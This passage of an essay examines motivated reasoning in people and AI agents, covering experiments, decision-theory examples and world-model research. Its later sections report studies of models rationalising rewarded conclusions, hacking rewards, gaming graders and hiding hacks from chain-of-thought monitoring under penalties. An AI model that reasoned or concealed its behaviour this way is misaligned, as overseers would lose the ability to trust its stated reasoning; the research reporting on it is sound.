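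Someone with no motive should learn nothing from the message about whether the source is truthful, because she thinks a truthful source and a lying one each had a 0.5 chance of saying "higher". Likewise, a robot with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge will hold would expect an expert and a guesser to be equally likely to predict failure. Thaler found that people nevertheless put more trust in messages that favoured their own political side.

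The method depends on people stating their guesses carefully. If someone thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the number is higher than her guess, she should give a probability of 0.6 that a message saying "higher" is true. Careless guesses that lean away from a person's real opinion could therefore look like motivated reasoning.

Jettinghoff's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Believe What You Will*, begins with four studies of weak information, such as anecdotes and the opinion of a single non-expert. People were more willing to count this as evidence when it supported what they wanted to believe. Jettinghoff argues that this is harder to excuse than being sceptical about a surprising study. But the second robot also came to trust its source more because they agreed, so a preference for favourable anecdotes doesn't prove a motive by itself.

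Later studies in the thesis challenge the common assumption, which Kunda shared, that people don't notice their goals are biasing them. Jettinghoff asked participants what should guide their factual beliefs, and many approved of social, emotional and especially moral goals as well as accuracy. Those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. Even people who said they cared only about evidence counted anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to. If this is right, some people may not need the illusion of objectivity, because they think the good a belief does can justify holding it.

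### Separating the two causes in a model

In Rigoli's two-stage model, prior beliefs and trust in a source affect the probability calculated in the first stage, while wishes affect only the second stage.

The human traveller with the robot's payoffs gave the bridge a 0.6 chance of holding but came to believe that it would fail, because accepting that it would hold was worthwhile only above a probability of 0.9. A second traveller, who cares only about being right, might also say that it will fail because she gives it a 0.4 chance of holding. We can't tell from their stated beliefs which of them is motivated. But if good news raised both probabilities by 0.2, the second traveller would change her mind at 0.6, while the first would still expect failure at 0.8. If both became waterproof, so that the loss from a fall was only 4, only the first would change his mind.

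Rigoli defines confidence as the gap between the expected value of the chosen belief and that of the next best. The first traveller's confidence is 4 − (−14) = 18, although the probability that he is right is only 0.4. Higher stakes should therefore be able to make a person more confident without any new evidence, a prediction that can also be tested.

The model also seems to predict that paying people for accuracy will reduce their bias. Suppose a participant in the shock experiment puts the chance that she saw the dangerous pattern at 0.6, and believing she saw the safe one would spare her dread worth 3. If a correct belief earns 1, believing in the dangerous pattern is worth 0.6 and believing in the safe one is worth 0.4 + 3 = 3.4. If a correct belief earns 20, the values are 12 and 11, so she should accept the bad news. Engelmann and colleagues found this reduction in bias only where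 people could improve their evidence. Perhaps the unconscious calculation leaves out the bonus, or perhaps the second stage doesn't really weigh gains and losses.

### Why people might reason this way

One popular explanation is that motivated reasoning helps us persuade others, because we argue more convincingly for what we believe. There is some evidence for this. Engelmann and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of their team in which people deceived themselves to be more persuasive. They also cite a study of people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the pandemic. These people underestimated the risk to others but not to themselves, which suggests they wanted to justify their behaviour.

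In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, Wentworth replies that people deceive themselves in many situations where there is nobody to persuade, such as staying up late playing a computer game. People also convince themselves that they did nothing wrong when an apology would clearly have served them better. The experiments on shocks and losses support Wentworth, since the participants had no audience for their answers. An evolved habit of self-persuasion might still operate when a person is alone, but then that explanation becomes harder to test.

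Wentworth thinks motivated reasoning was never useful. On his account, the human brain recently acquired a planner that looks far ahead, alongside an older one that seeks immediate pleasure. The older planner tries out thoughts until one gets the newer planner to agree, and evolution hasn't had time to fix this. People feel immediate relief when they think no shock is coming, which fits the account well. But a commenter pointed out that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets and competitors overrate their chances, although neither seems to gain anything immediate unless the belief itself is pleasant.

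Byrnes, replying to Wentworth, compares motivated reasoning to the human "trait" of not flying, which needs no evolutionary explanation. In his view, it comes with how people and other mammals plan, by searching for thoughts that seem good and dropping those that don't. He doubts that evolution had any elegant way to prevent this.

The experiments fit this explanation only partly. It explains why people did better when they counted the dots, since counting leaves less room for choosing among thoughts. But if anxiety forces attention onto threats, as Byrnes thinks, we might expect anxious people to be less wishful, and Engelmann and colleagues found weak evidence that they are more so. The explanation also gives no obvious reason why a possible loss produces wishful thinking when a possible gain does not.

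In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander suggests that reward trains some of the brain circuits that form beliefs. He gives the example of someone who suspects she is behind on her taxes and dreads opening her budgeting program. If reward fully controlled her beliefs, she could learn to be certain that her taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would convince her otherwise. If reward had only a small influence, she might learn not to check. Alexander speculates that the brain handles unfamiliar subjects such as taxes and politics partly with circuits that reward can train.

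If reward were training people's judgements during the experiments, each shock should have made them slightly worse at recognising the dangerous pattern. Engelmann and colleagues looked for an effect of past shocks and losses on later wishful thinking and found none in any of the four experiments. The bias also didn't grow steadily with practice, though learning from before the experiments could still have produced it. Festinger and Carlsmith's results also count against the simplest version of the idea, that reward strengthens whatever opinion a person has just expressed. Students paid $20 changed their minds less than those paid $1, but the experiment was small and the 2024 replication didn't vary payment.

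These explanations overlap. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay combined the last two, proposing that the brain learns from reward which thoughts to pursue and seldom finds out that it was wrong about something like politics. But the explanations make some different predictions and imply different risks for artificial agents.

| Explanation | Bias should be strongest when | An artificial agent is at risk if |
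|---|---|---|
| Persuading others | There is somebody to convince | It gains by convincing people of what it believes |
| Short-range planner | An immediate pleasure conflicts with a long-term plan | One of its planners has to get proposals past another |
| Search for good-seeming thoughts | Nothing forces attention onto the bad possibility | It picks its thoughts by how good they seem |
| Reward-trained beliefs | Recognising the truth has led to disappointment before | Reward trains the parts that form its beliefs |

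Wentworth says that finding similar motivated reasoning in many other mammals would be much stronger evidence that it is useful. It would also fit Byrnes's account, which covers all mammals, and count against explanations that rely on a planner only humans have. Byrnes asks how anyone could tell whether a mouse reasons this way. Experimenters could teach a mouse to report which of two patterns it saw by pressing one of two levers, then make one pattern a warning of a shock. If the mouse missed that pattern more often, it might be thinking wishfully, but it might also just be avoiding the lever it associates with the shock.

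An experimenter could separate the persuasion account from the others by telling some participants in the shock experiment that they will later have to convince a partner they saw the safe pattern. To test for reward learning, the experimenter could pair unfamiliar patterns with different rewards for different people, then stop the rewards and see whether the bias remains.

Designers of artificial agents can run more direct tests, because they can change one part of a system without changing the rest. For example, they could train two copies of the delivery robot on the same bridges, letting reward adjust the rust detector in only one of them. If only that copy began to miss rust, they could fix the problem by not letting reward adjust the detector. If both copies recognised rust equally well but stopped looking for other weaknesses whenever a delivery was urgent, that fix would not be enough,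 because the bias would come from how the robot chose what to look for.

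## Why hard inference may need goal-directed thinking

If a robot's bias comes from how it chooses what to think about, its designer could remove the bias by taking that choice away. The robot would then run the same fixed series of calculations at every bridge, whatever it was trying to achieve. This might work for simple problems, but on hard ones the robot would probably never reach an answer, because there are far more lines of thought than it has time to follow.

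### Reasoning as a search

Take the integral of x cos x. Integration by parts, a standard technique, splits the expression into two factors, differentiates one and integrates the other. If a student differentiates x and integrates cos x, the result is

∫ x cos x dx = x sin x − ∫ sin x dx = x sin x + cos x + C

If she does it the other way round, she gets

∫ x cos x dx = (x²/2) cos x + ½ ∫ x² sin x dx

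The second line is just as true as the first, but it leaves a harder integral than the one she started with. A reasoner that tried only to avoid errors would have no reason to prefer either step. The student prefers the first because she can see that it will get rid of the x. She is choosing a step for where it may lead, as a planner chooses actions.

A longer problem might take six lines to solve and offer ten valid steps at each line, which makes a million possible sequences. A student who can narrow each line down to two promising steps has only 64 to try. Worked solutions can teach her which steps people usually take, and that is predictive learning. But an unsolved problem has no worked solution, so she also has to learn from which of her own attempts succeeded. The gradient gap applies here as it does to any other action, and after a failed attempt she doesn't know which step led her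 off track.

Demski accepts that highly capable agents seem to need this kind of control over their own reasoning, but wants a framework that gives them the option without letting the instrumental system bias the epistemic system to make itself look good.

### What a calculation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald supplied part of such a framework in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action and asked how much it would improve the agent's next choice. In simplified form, the value of a computation c is

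V(c) = E[U(act chosen after c)] − E[U(best act now)] − cost of c

The agent works out both expectations from its present beliefs.

Suppose the robot already has all the measurements it needs for a full stress calculation, which would settle whether the bridge will hold. The delay would reduce its payoff by 1. Like the engineer's perfect inspection, the calculation improves the robot's choice by 3.6, for a net gain of 3.6 − 1 = 2.6, so the robot should do it. Good's theorem covers only free information, and thinking takes time, so the robot has to ration its thinking.

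The value changes with the robot's credence that the bridge will hold:

| Credence | Best act now | Improvement from the calculation | Value after a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Road | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | Road | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | Road | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | Either | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | Cross | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | Cross | 0.54 | −0.46 |

The calculation is worth most at a credence of 0.9, where the two routes are equally good. A system that aimed only for accuracy would instead allocate time according to the squared error it could expect to remove, p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. It would therefore spend as much time on a bridge the robot was almost certain to avoid as on one where the calculation would decide the route. *The Credit Assignment Problem* raises this practical worry about keeping goals out of the epistemic system altogether.

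Working out the exact value of every possible computation would take longer than doing the computations, so Russell and Wefald used approximations. One was to value each step as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can undervalue steps that are useful only in combination. Suppose the stress calculation has two halves that each carry a penalty of 0.5, and the first half reveals nothing by itself. Judged alone, the first half is worth −0.5, so the robot never starts and misses the 2.6 it could have gained. Long proofs consist largely of steps like this, so to find them an agent needs some learned sense of which unfinished work looks promising.

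### Choosing the question without choosing the answer

In this scheme, the robot's goals determine whether it does the stress calculation, and the laws of mechanics and arithmetic determine the result. A protected belief layer could allow goals that much influence. The planner would submit questions and a time limit, and the epistemic system would answer the questions by rules the planner could not change.

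The separation fails if the planner judges a line of thought by how good the planner's prospects will look afterwards. Suppose the robot could briefly list reasons why old cables last, with no loss of payoff, and that this would always leave it with a credence of 0.95. Crossing would then look worth 7, which is 3 more than the road, so the list would seem better than the honest calculation, which is worth 2.6. By the robot's present beliefs, however, making the list would lead it to cross a bridge where it expects −14. That is 18 less than the road, so the list is worth −18. Russell and Wefald's definition gives the right answer only if the agent uses its present beliefs, just as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent uses its present utility function.

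Another difficulty remains whichever formula is used. A hard question usually breaks up into hundreds of smaller ones for the epistemic system to answer, and the planner may choose each one. Even a planner that shows the robot only true theorems can mislead it by showing them in a convenient order. Letting the planner choose questions is therefore safe when the calculation runs to the end and settles the matter, but if it stops early, the epistemic system has to account for how the planner chose them.

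Valuing thoughts by their effect on decisions would nevertheless fix one of the faults that Byrnes described. His engineer avoided looking for flaws in a widget because every thought in the search ended with the widget failing. A robot that valued thoughts by their effect on decisions would have a reason to look for bad news. If it is about to cross the bridge with a credence of 0.95 that the bridge will hold, the stress calculation raises the expected value of its choice by 2.7, and all of that gain comes from the 5 per cent chance of discovering that the bridge will fail.

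Byrnes has considered a related remedy, in which an AI would count an imagined failure against a plan when choosing what to do, but as a success when looking for flaws. He suspects, without much confidence, that this wouldn't work. An agent may need to do both at once, and it has to divide its time between them, so it must value both on a single scale. Russell and Wefald's measure is such a scale, but an agent has to estimate it, usually from experience. If its estimates are biased against unpleasant questions, the engineer's original problem remains.

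### Byrnes's dilemma

In a footnote to *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes argues that no practical AI design can rule out motivated reasoning. If an AI can apply its full intelligence and motivation to improving its own thinking and choosing useful information to learn from, it will be at least somewhat open to motivated reasoning, because the same control lets it steer away from unwelcome thoughts. Byrnes finds it hard to believe that an AI without this ability will ever do innovative science at a human level.

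Byrnes's two examples of AIs without this control are GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and AIXItl, a cut-down version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run. AIXItl considers every program up to a fixed length, whatever problem it faces. With a limit of 100 bits, there are more than 10³⁰ such programs. Byrnes concedes that a designer could keep an AI's desires from affecting its beliefs, but he expects that such an AI would be severely limited or learn very slowly.

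He is not very worried about the AI that does have control. He thinks a sufficiently smart one would notice, as people do, that accurate beliefs are useful, and would teach itself habits to correct for its biases. This is plausible for an agent that wants accurate beliefs to serve its other goals, but it is less reassuring about an agent like Talbott's novelist, who would rather believe in her book even if it is bad.

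The dilemma depends on how much control an AI needs. Today's language models don't choose what to learn from as a scientist does. Their developers pick the training data, and a model's connection strengths normally stay fixed while it works on a problem. But a model that reasons in writing before it answers does choose thoughts, in the sense that it tries one method, drops it and tries another, and training has shaped those choices. If an AI must control its own education to be creative, then current models lack what Byrnes thinks science requires, yet they have done original mathematics. If control over its thoughts is enough, these models already meet his requirement, and we should expect to find motivated reasoning in them.

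The second reading fits his argument better. His account of the engineer needs only a thinker that keeps some thoughts and discards others.

### Rewarding correct answers

Language models acquired most of this control through reward training. An automatic grader rewards the model only for reaching the correct final answer, as with DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose a model stops at its first answer half the time and is right in 30 per cent of those cases. The other half of the time it checks its answer, starts again if the check fails, and is right in 50 per cent of cases. The average reward is 0.4, so checking earns 0.1 more than average and stopping earns 0.1 less. A method such as GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average for the same question, therefore makes checking more common, even if nobody tells the model to check.

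Training on reward can greatly improve a model's reasoning. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its reasoning model R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition after training on reward, without worked examples of reasoning. Both scores came from the same network, so a bigger model or better training text can't explain the rise.

This is compatible with the lesson of Ned and the spider, even though reward shapes how the model reaches its conclusions. Ned's frights depended on what he recognised, so he could avoid them by failing to recognise spiders. But a model can't get more reward by coming to believe that 7 × 8 is 54, because its beliefs don't change the answer key. When the reward is for being right and the grader is reliable, reinforcement learning pushes a model's answers in the same direction as predictive learning would. It is a cruder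 method, though, because it also reinforces wrong steps that happened to come before a correct answer.

Models of this kind have since produced original mathematics. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, a straightforward query to a chatbot settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem, and experts called the method "clever" and "elegant". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August 2026, with solutions to two problems posed by Paul Erdős among its results. People at OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts, but AI generated the mathematical arguments.

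None of this came from GPT-4, so Byrnes's doubts about systems like it have held up so far. This is weaker support than it may seem, because newer models differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides how they learned to direct their reasoning. The R1-Zero result is better evidence that directing the reasoning matters, although competition problems are very different from research.

### A checker the thinker cannot alter

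The exponent of matrix multiplication is a good example of how indirect a search can be and still end in a reliable belief. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, which is an exponent of 3. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969 and that others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

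In October and November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows therefore takes about 10⁹ steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10¹² for the schoolbook method and 10⁸ if the exponent had been 2. The October paper showed that 9/4 is achievable. Human researchers soon proved this in other ways, and the computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote it up with an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

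The November paper showed that no algorithm can beat 9/4. The proof supposes that one does, and uses it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so there can be no such algorithm. Nothing about multiplying grids of numbers suggests lists of words, and the step makes sense only because of the contradiction it leads to many pages later.

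A reasoner that searches this freely will also produce many bad arguments. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The prover's goals can influence which lemmas it tries and how long it persists with them, but not whether Lean accepts the proof.

This matters more as the search gets larger. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate proofs, of which one is valid, and a careless grader passes 1 per cent of the invalid ones. About 11 candidates pass, and ten of them are wrong. If the system then learns from what passed, most of the lessons are about how to get past the grader. In the integral example, the student can check her answer by differentiating it, which takes no ingenuity:

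d/dx (x sin x + cos x) = sin x + x cos x − sin x = x cos x

However much she wanted to be finished, x sin x alone would have failed the test.

Even if a checker verified every step perfectly, a prover with enough freedom could cheat by proving a slightly different theorem or adding a convenient axiom. For example, it could "prove" that the exponent is 9/4 by assuming it as an axiom, which would be the mathematical equivalent of the robot overwriting its credence. A second tool, Comparator, guards against both by checking that a formal proof establishes exactly the stated theorem and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

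Lean guarantees only what the formal statement contains, so someone still has to read that statement. Maier points out that the formal version of the theorem covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, while the written paper also allows division. The difference hardly matters to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields (number systems such as the real numbers) division can be removed without changing it. OpenAI has also run into trouble with work it did not formalise. In October it withdrew three such papers in algebraic geometry after a sign error came to light.

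Few questions can be checked by something like Lean. For most of what people ask a language model, the grader is a person, another model or an incomplete set of tests, and the model may know a lot about it. *Why do models task game* investigates models that score well on a task without doing what the user wanted. It found that changing DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points changed whether the model did this. So a model that can't edit its grader may still learn to satisfy it in the wrong way.

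### Rewarding a conclusion

When training rewards a particular conclusion instead of a correct one, a model's reasoning can shift to support that conclusion. Howe and Carroll (2025) showed this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* using Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They trained it to favour certain answers, then gave it written principles that called for different ones.

| Questions | Training rewarded | Later principles called for |
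|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful requests | Complying | Weighing the user's intent and the risks |
| 288 choices between a safe option and a gamble | The safe option | The gamble |
| The same 288 | The gamble | The safe option |
| 299 choices between a reward now and a larger one later | The reward now | The larger one later |
| The same 299 | The larger one later | The reward now |

The model wrote out its thinking before each answer. For every training question, Howe and Carroll generated 16 responses, scored them, and trained the model towards the best and away from the worst. In the four settings with two options, the score was 1 for recommending the favoured option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for formatting errors. The score didn't depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning was part of each response, so training reinforced whatever thinking had come before the favoured answer. After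 ten rounds, the model usually earned the maximum reward.

Howe and Carroll set aside about a fifth of the questions for testing and added the principles to the prompt only during testing. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less, and gave reasons for not doing so. In one test, a samurai had to choose between a fine sword now and a legendary one in a year. Under the principles, the model was supposed to recommend whatever offered the greatest long-term benefit. But it had learned to prefer immediate rewards, so it recommended the fine sword. It argued that the legendary one might disappoint and added, "I may not even need it in a year."

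Each of those points has some merit. The bias lies in the selection, as it did for Byrnes's reader with his 50 true stories.

To measure this, Howe and Carroll gave the principles, the question and the model's reasoning to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose in all five settings as the first model came to ignore the principles.

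The judge's scale is rough. The model that had learned to prefer safe options now had principles in favour of gambling. After the first round of training, it still followed those principles in almost 60 per cent of its answers, but the judge rated only 45 per cent of its reasoning as mostly genuine or better. So in roughly 15 per cent of cases or more, the judge gave a lower rating to reasoning that had led to the answer the principles called for. With an earlier version of its instructions, the judge had made the opposite error and missed 20 per cent of the motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll also found that motivated reasoning can sometimes persuade a weaker model that checks it.

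A judge like this can't easily tell a motivated model from one that has misunderstood the principles, and the same problem arises in studies of people. But Howe and Carroll could choose the motive, as Engelmann and colleagues did when they varied which pattern meant a shock. Copies of the same model, trained to favour opposite options, misread their principles in opposite directions, which poor comprehension alone wouldn't cause.

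It is harder to tell whether the reasoning led the model to its answer or whether the model had already settled on the answer and wrote the reasoning to match. In the four settings with two options, the prompt asked the model which response it thought was right before it went through the principles, which practically invites rationalisation. Howe and Carroll found that asking this first made the effect stronger. When they asked the model only to apply the principles rigorously, it complied more often on average, but in most settings its compliance still fell during training. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for signs of motivated reasoning in a model's internal activity before and after it writes its reasoning.

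So there is fair evidence for the first half of Byrnes's dilemma, that an AI able to steer its own thinking is open to motivated reasoning, but this evidence doesn't confirm his explanation. His engineer drops a line of thought because it is unpleasant, whereas Llama had learned to reach a conclusion and to produce whatever text usually came before it. Scott Alexander's suggestion that reward trains some of the circuits that form beliefs fits Llama's behavior better.

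Howe and Carroll acknowledge that they used one small model and ran each experiment once, so they report no margins of error. They also acknowledge that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. They suggest that a model might have less room for motivated reasoning on problems it can solve only by working through them, which would be good news for mathematics, but they didn't test this.

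### Penalising the written reasoning

An obvious remedy is to penalise bad reasoning directly. Google reports that it did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any released model, when a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading) also applied to what the model wrote while thinking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report of October 2026.

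Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of its hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If the model had begun with 100 hacks, and their number had grown in line with their traces in the solutions, there would have been 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the model's thoughts, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less often.

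The result is a problem for Demski's proposal to let the epistemic system see the planner's intentions. If training punished the robot for noting that it had inspected only the sounder end of a bridge, the robot might stop writing such notes but keep inspecting only that end. Without those notes, the epistemic system could no longer discount the favourable report.

A model's reasoning can also fail to match its behaviour when nobody penalises the content of the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that openly available models consistently learned to hack their rewards. In runs that included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, they learned to hack while writing as though they were honestly trying to solve the problem. The penalty may have helped to preserve honest-sounding reasoning because it was closer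 to what the original model would have written.

### How general is the harm?

Other findings suggest that reward training needn't do this much damage. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced most of the safety-relevant traits it examined in Gemini to the model's initial training on text combined with training on example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seemed to matter less. This surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, by contrast, every training example pushed the model towards the same kind of conclusion.

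Developers also seem to be getting better at preventing hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given Google's experience, this decline is much more reassuring if evaluators found less cheating in the solutions themselves than if models only mentioned cheating less often.

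A model that cheats less may still reason with bias, as Llama did when it advised the samurai without breaking the rules of any test. Howe and Carroll propose an experiment closer to how companies train their models, in which only 5 per cent of the training examples would reward a conclusion that the principles forbid. The model might reason badly about 5 per cent of the time, or it might ignore those examples altogether. It might also learn to recognise the users who reward that conclusion and use motivated reasoning only with them.

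## Models and update rules that depend on goals

Llama gave the samurai bad advice because training had rewarded a conclusion, but goals can also affect beliefs without biasing them. The delivery robot has no beliefs about the fish under the bridge because fish make no difference to its deliveries, and this isn't motivated reasoning. An agent with limited memory has to leave most of the world out of its model, and Demski worried that a strict split between beliefs and goals would stop it from leaving out the right things. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy went further, arguing that for some agents even the rule for updating beliefs has to depend on goals.

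### Models that only need to get the values right

Engineers usually train a world model to predict what will happen next as accurately as possible, and think about planning afterwards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should build its model with the planning in mind. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a basic step in calculating how good a situation is:

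T[v](s) = E[ r + γ × v(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the state that action leads to, v gives the value of each state, and γ is the discount factor. The policy picks the action, and the model supplies the reward and the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this calculation always gives the same answer with both.

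Suppose the river sweeps a fallen robot to the left bank in one world and to the right bank in another. Being stranded on either bank is worth −50, and the bridge holds with probability 0.6 in both worlds. Crossing is therefore worth −14 in both, so the robot can use one model for both worlds that omits the current's direction.

A value-equivalent model can also be false. A model that predicts that every robot trying to cross gets stuck halfway, in a state worth −14, would give the right value for crossing even though this never happens. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that a model that always predicts a single next state can be good enough for one-step decisions even when the actual next state is random. A robot with such a model might choose well without storing the credence of 0.6.

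Grimm and colleagues compared the two approaches on small tasks, such as finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Value-equivalent models generally led to better choices than models trained for accuracy, especially when the models had little capacity. The researchers argue that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that uses a learned model to plan its moves in chess, Go and Atari games.

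Training these models has a trap, though. One method draws an outcome from the model and another from the real world, then penalises the squared difference between their values. Suppose the robot's model gives the bridge a probability q of holding. A safe crossing and a fall differ by 60, so the penalty is 3,600 whenever the model draws one and the world delivers the other. Since the bridge really holds 60 per cent of the time, the average penalty is

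3,600 × [0.4q + 0.6(1 − q)] = 2,160 − 720q

This is smallest when q is 1, so training would teach the robot that the bridge always holds. The method doesn't favour good outcomes, though the error looks like wishful thinking. If the bridge held 40 per cent of the time, the same method would push q to 0. Voelcker and colleagues show that the method favours models with too little variance, and they correct this by drawing at least two outcomes from the model and subtracting their estimated variance. The best q is then 0.6 again. Models that predict a single outcome, as MuZero's does, don't have this problem.

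### When the goals change

Now suppose the robot gets new owners, who have a workshop on the left bank and count being stranded there as a loss of only 1. If the current runs left, crossing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, so the robot should cross. If the current runs right, crossing is still worth −14. The robot can't use its old model to decide, because that model left out the current.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured this effect in a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the grid, and six of them, including one for a colour, make no difference to the task. Wang and colleagues added errors to a perfect model. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, but one reached the goal 97 per cent of the time and the other 37 per cent, because only the second had serious errors in the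 numbers that mattered. They then changed the task so that the colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. A model with errors in the colour now reached the goal 82 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent.

Leaving things out is also harder than this suggests. When Wang and colleagues trained neural networks to model the grid, a network that learned all twelve numbers succeeded 75 per cent of the time. One that dropped the six irrelevant numbers succeeded 4 per cent of the time, because its predictions drifted away from its training data. Giving extra weight to the relevant numbers lowered success to 35 per cent. Giving extra weight to rare but decisive events, such as picking up the key, produced 79 per cent success, which is too close to 75 to count as a clear improvement. These results come from one tiny world, but they are a reason not to simply delete whatever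 the present goal doesn't need.

Other recent papers also describe models that depend on the task. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, say that learned models are generally tied to the task they were trained on. Their alternative predicts reward from only a few labelled features, so the agent can take on new goals defined by those features without more experience. *AnyGoal* (2026), a test of whether world models carry over to new goals, points out that the training data often come from agents that were already pursuing a goal. For example, a robot that has always taken the road has no records of what happens on the bridge. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes that anyone who calls a model accurate should first state which policies, values and outcomes they have in mind.

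An agent's goals can do less damage to its beliefs if it uses them only to choose which questions to investigate, then answers those questions from the evidence. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent identify what it needed to understand before acting. They then searched records of past attempts for relevant evidence and trained the agent on the results. This worked better than training the agent to predict its next observation.

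An agent with many goals can leave less out of its model. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and value functions are added, until only the true model remains. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) give the example of a maze with one goal, where the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. Two squares that are equally far away have the same value, but richer rewards or more goals can give them different values. They recovered an almost perfect model of a four-room maze from the values an agent had learned, using one goal when moves were predictable, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent sometimes teleported.

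Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something similar about behaviour. Suppose an agent can pursue any chain of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal every transition probability P in its environment to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a perfect agent can pursue chains of 49 sub-goals, an observer could use its choices to estimate a true probability of 0.6 to within 0.1. For rare events, the allowed error can be larger than the probability itself. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the same formula allows an error of about 0.006, so the agent may behave as if it never happened. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other,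 which isn't true if, for example, a robot can fall into a river and be unable to get out.

### Feelings as part of categories

People's goals also affect how they sort the things they model. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes argues that the brain treats valence, its signal of how good or bad a thought is, as a kind of sense data alongside appearance and smell, and so groups things partly by valence. "Pest" is an obvious example of such a grouping. "Religion" is a less obvious one, but someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is apt to say that Scientology isn't really a religion.

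Such categories help people make decisions. A robot could put rusty bridges, flooded fords and icy lanes into one category, "bad crossings", and treat them all with the same care, although they have little in common physically. Byrnes guesses that this is why evolution gave valence such a large role in our categories.

The same categories make discussion harder. Two people who feel differently about religion mean different categories by the word, so they can argue about whether something is a religion without disagreeing about any other fact. Byrnes sees nothing wrong with using "cult" to mean a tight-knit ideological group that the speaker dislikes, but finds it misleading if the speaker also insists that the word has nothing to do with how anyone feels.

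Survey answers can mislead in the same way. In a study from 2000, people tended to rate technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives as either low in risk and high in benefit or the reverse. The researchers concluded that people relied on a general feeling about each technology. Byrnes suspects some participants simply took "beneficial" to mean "good overall".

He adds that a feeling can be evidence, because good qualities often go together. A company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes good tyres too. The danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the robot dislikes a bridge only because of its rust, but treats the dislike as a second warning, as strong as the first. The odds that the bridge will hold fall from 3:2 to 3:4, and the robot's credence drops from 0.6 to 0.43, although it has learned nothing more about the cables.

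### Hypotheses that leave things open

Demski complained that a protected belief layer seems to split an agent in two. Kosoy replied that this split doesn't exist for reinforcement learners with incomplete hypotheses, because their update rule depends on the utility function and, in some sense, even on the policy.

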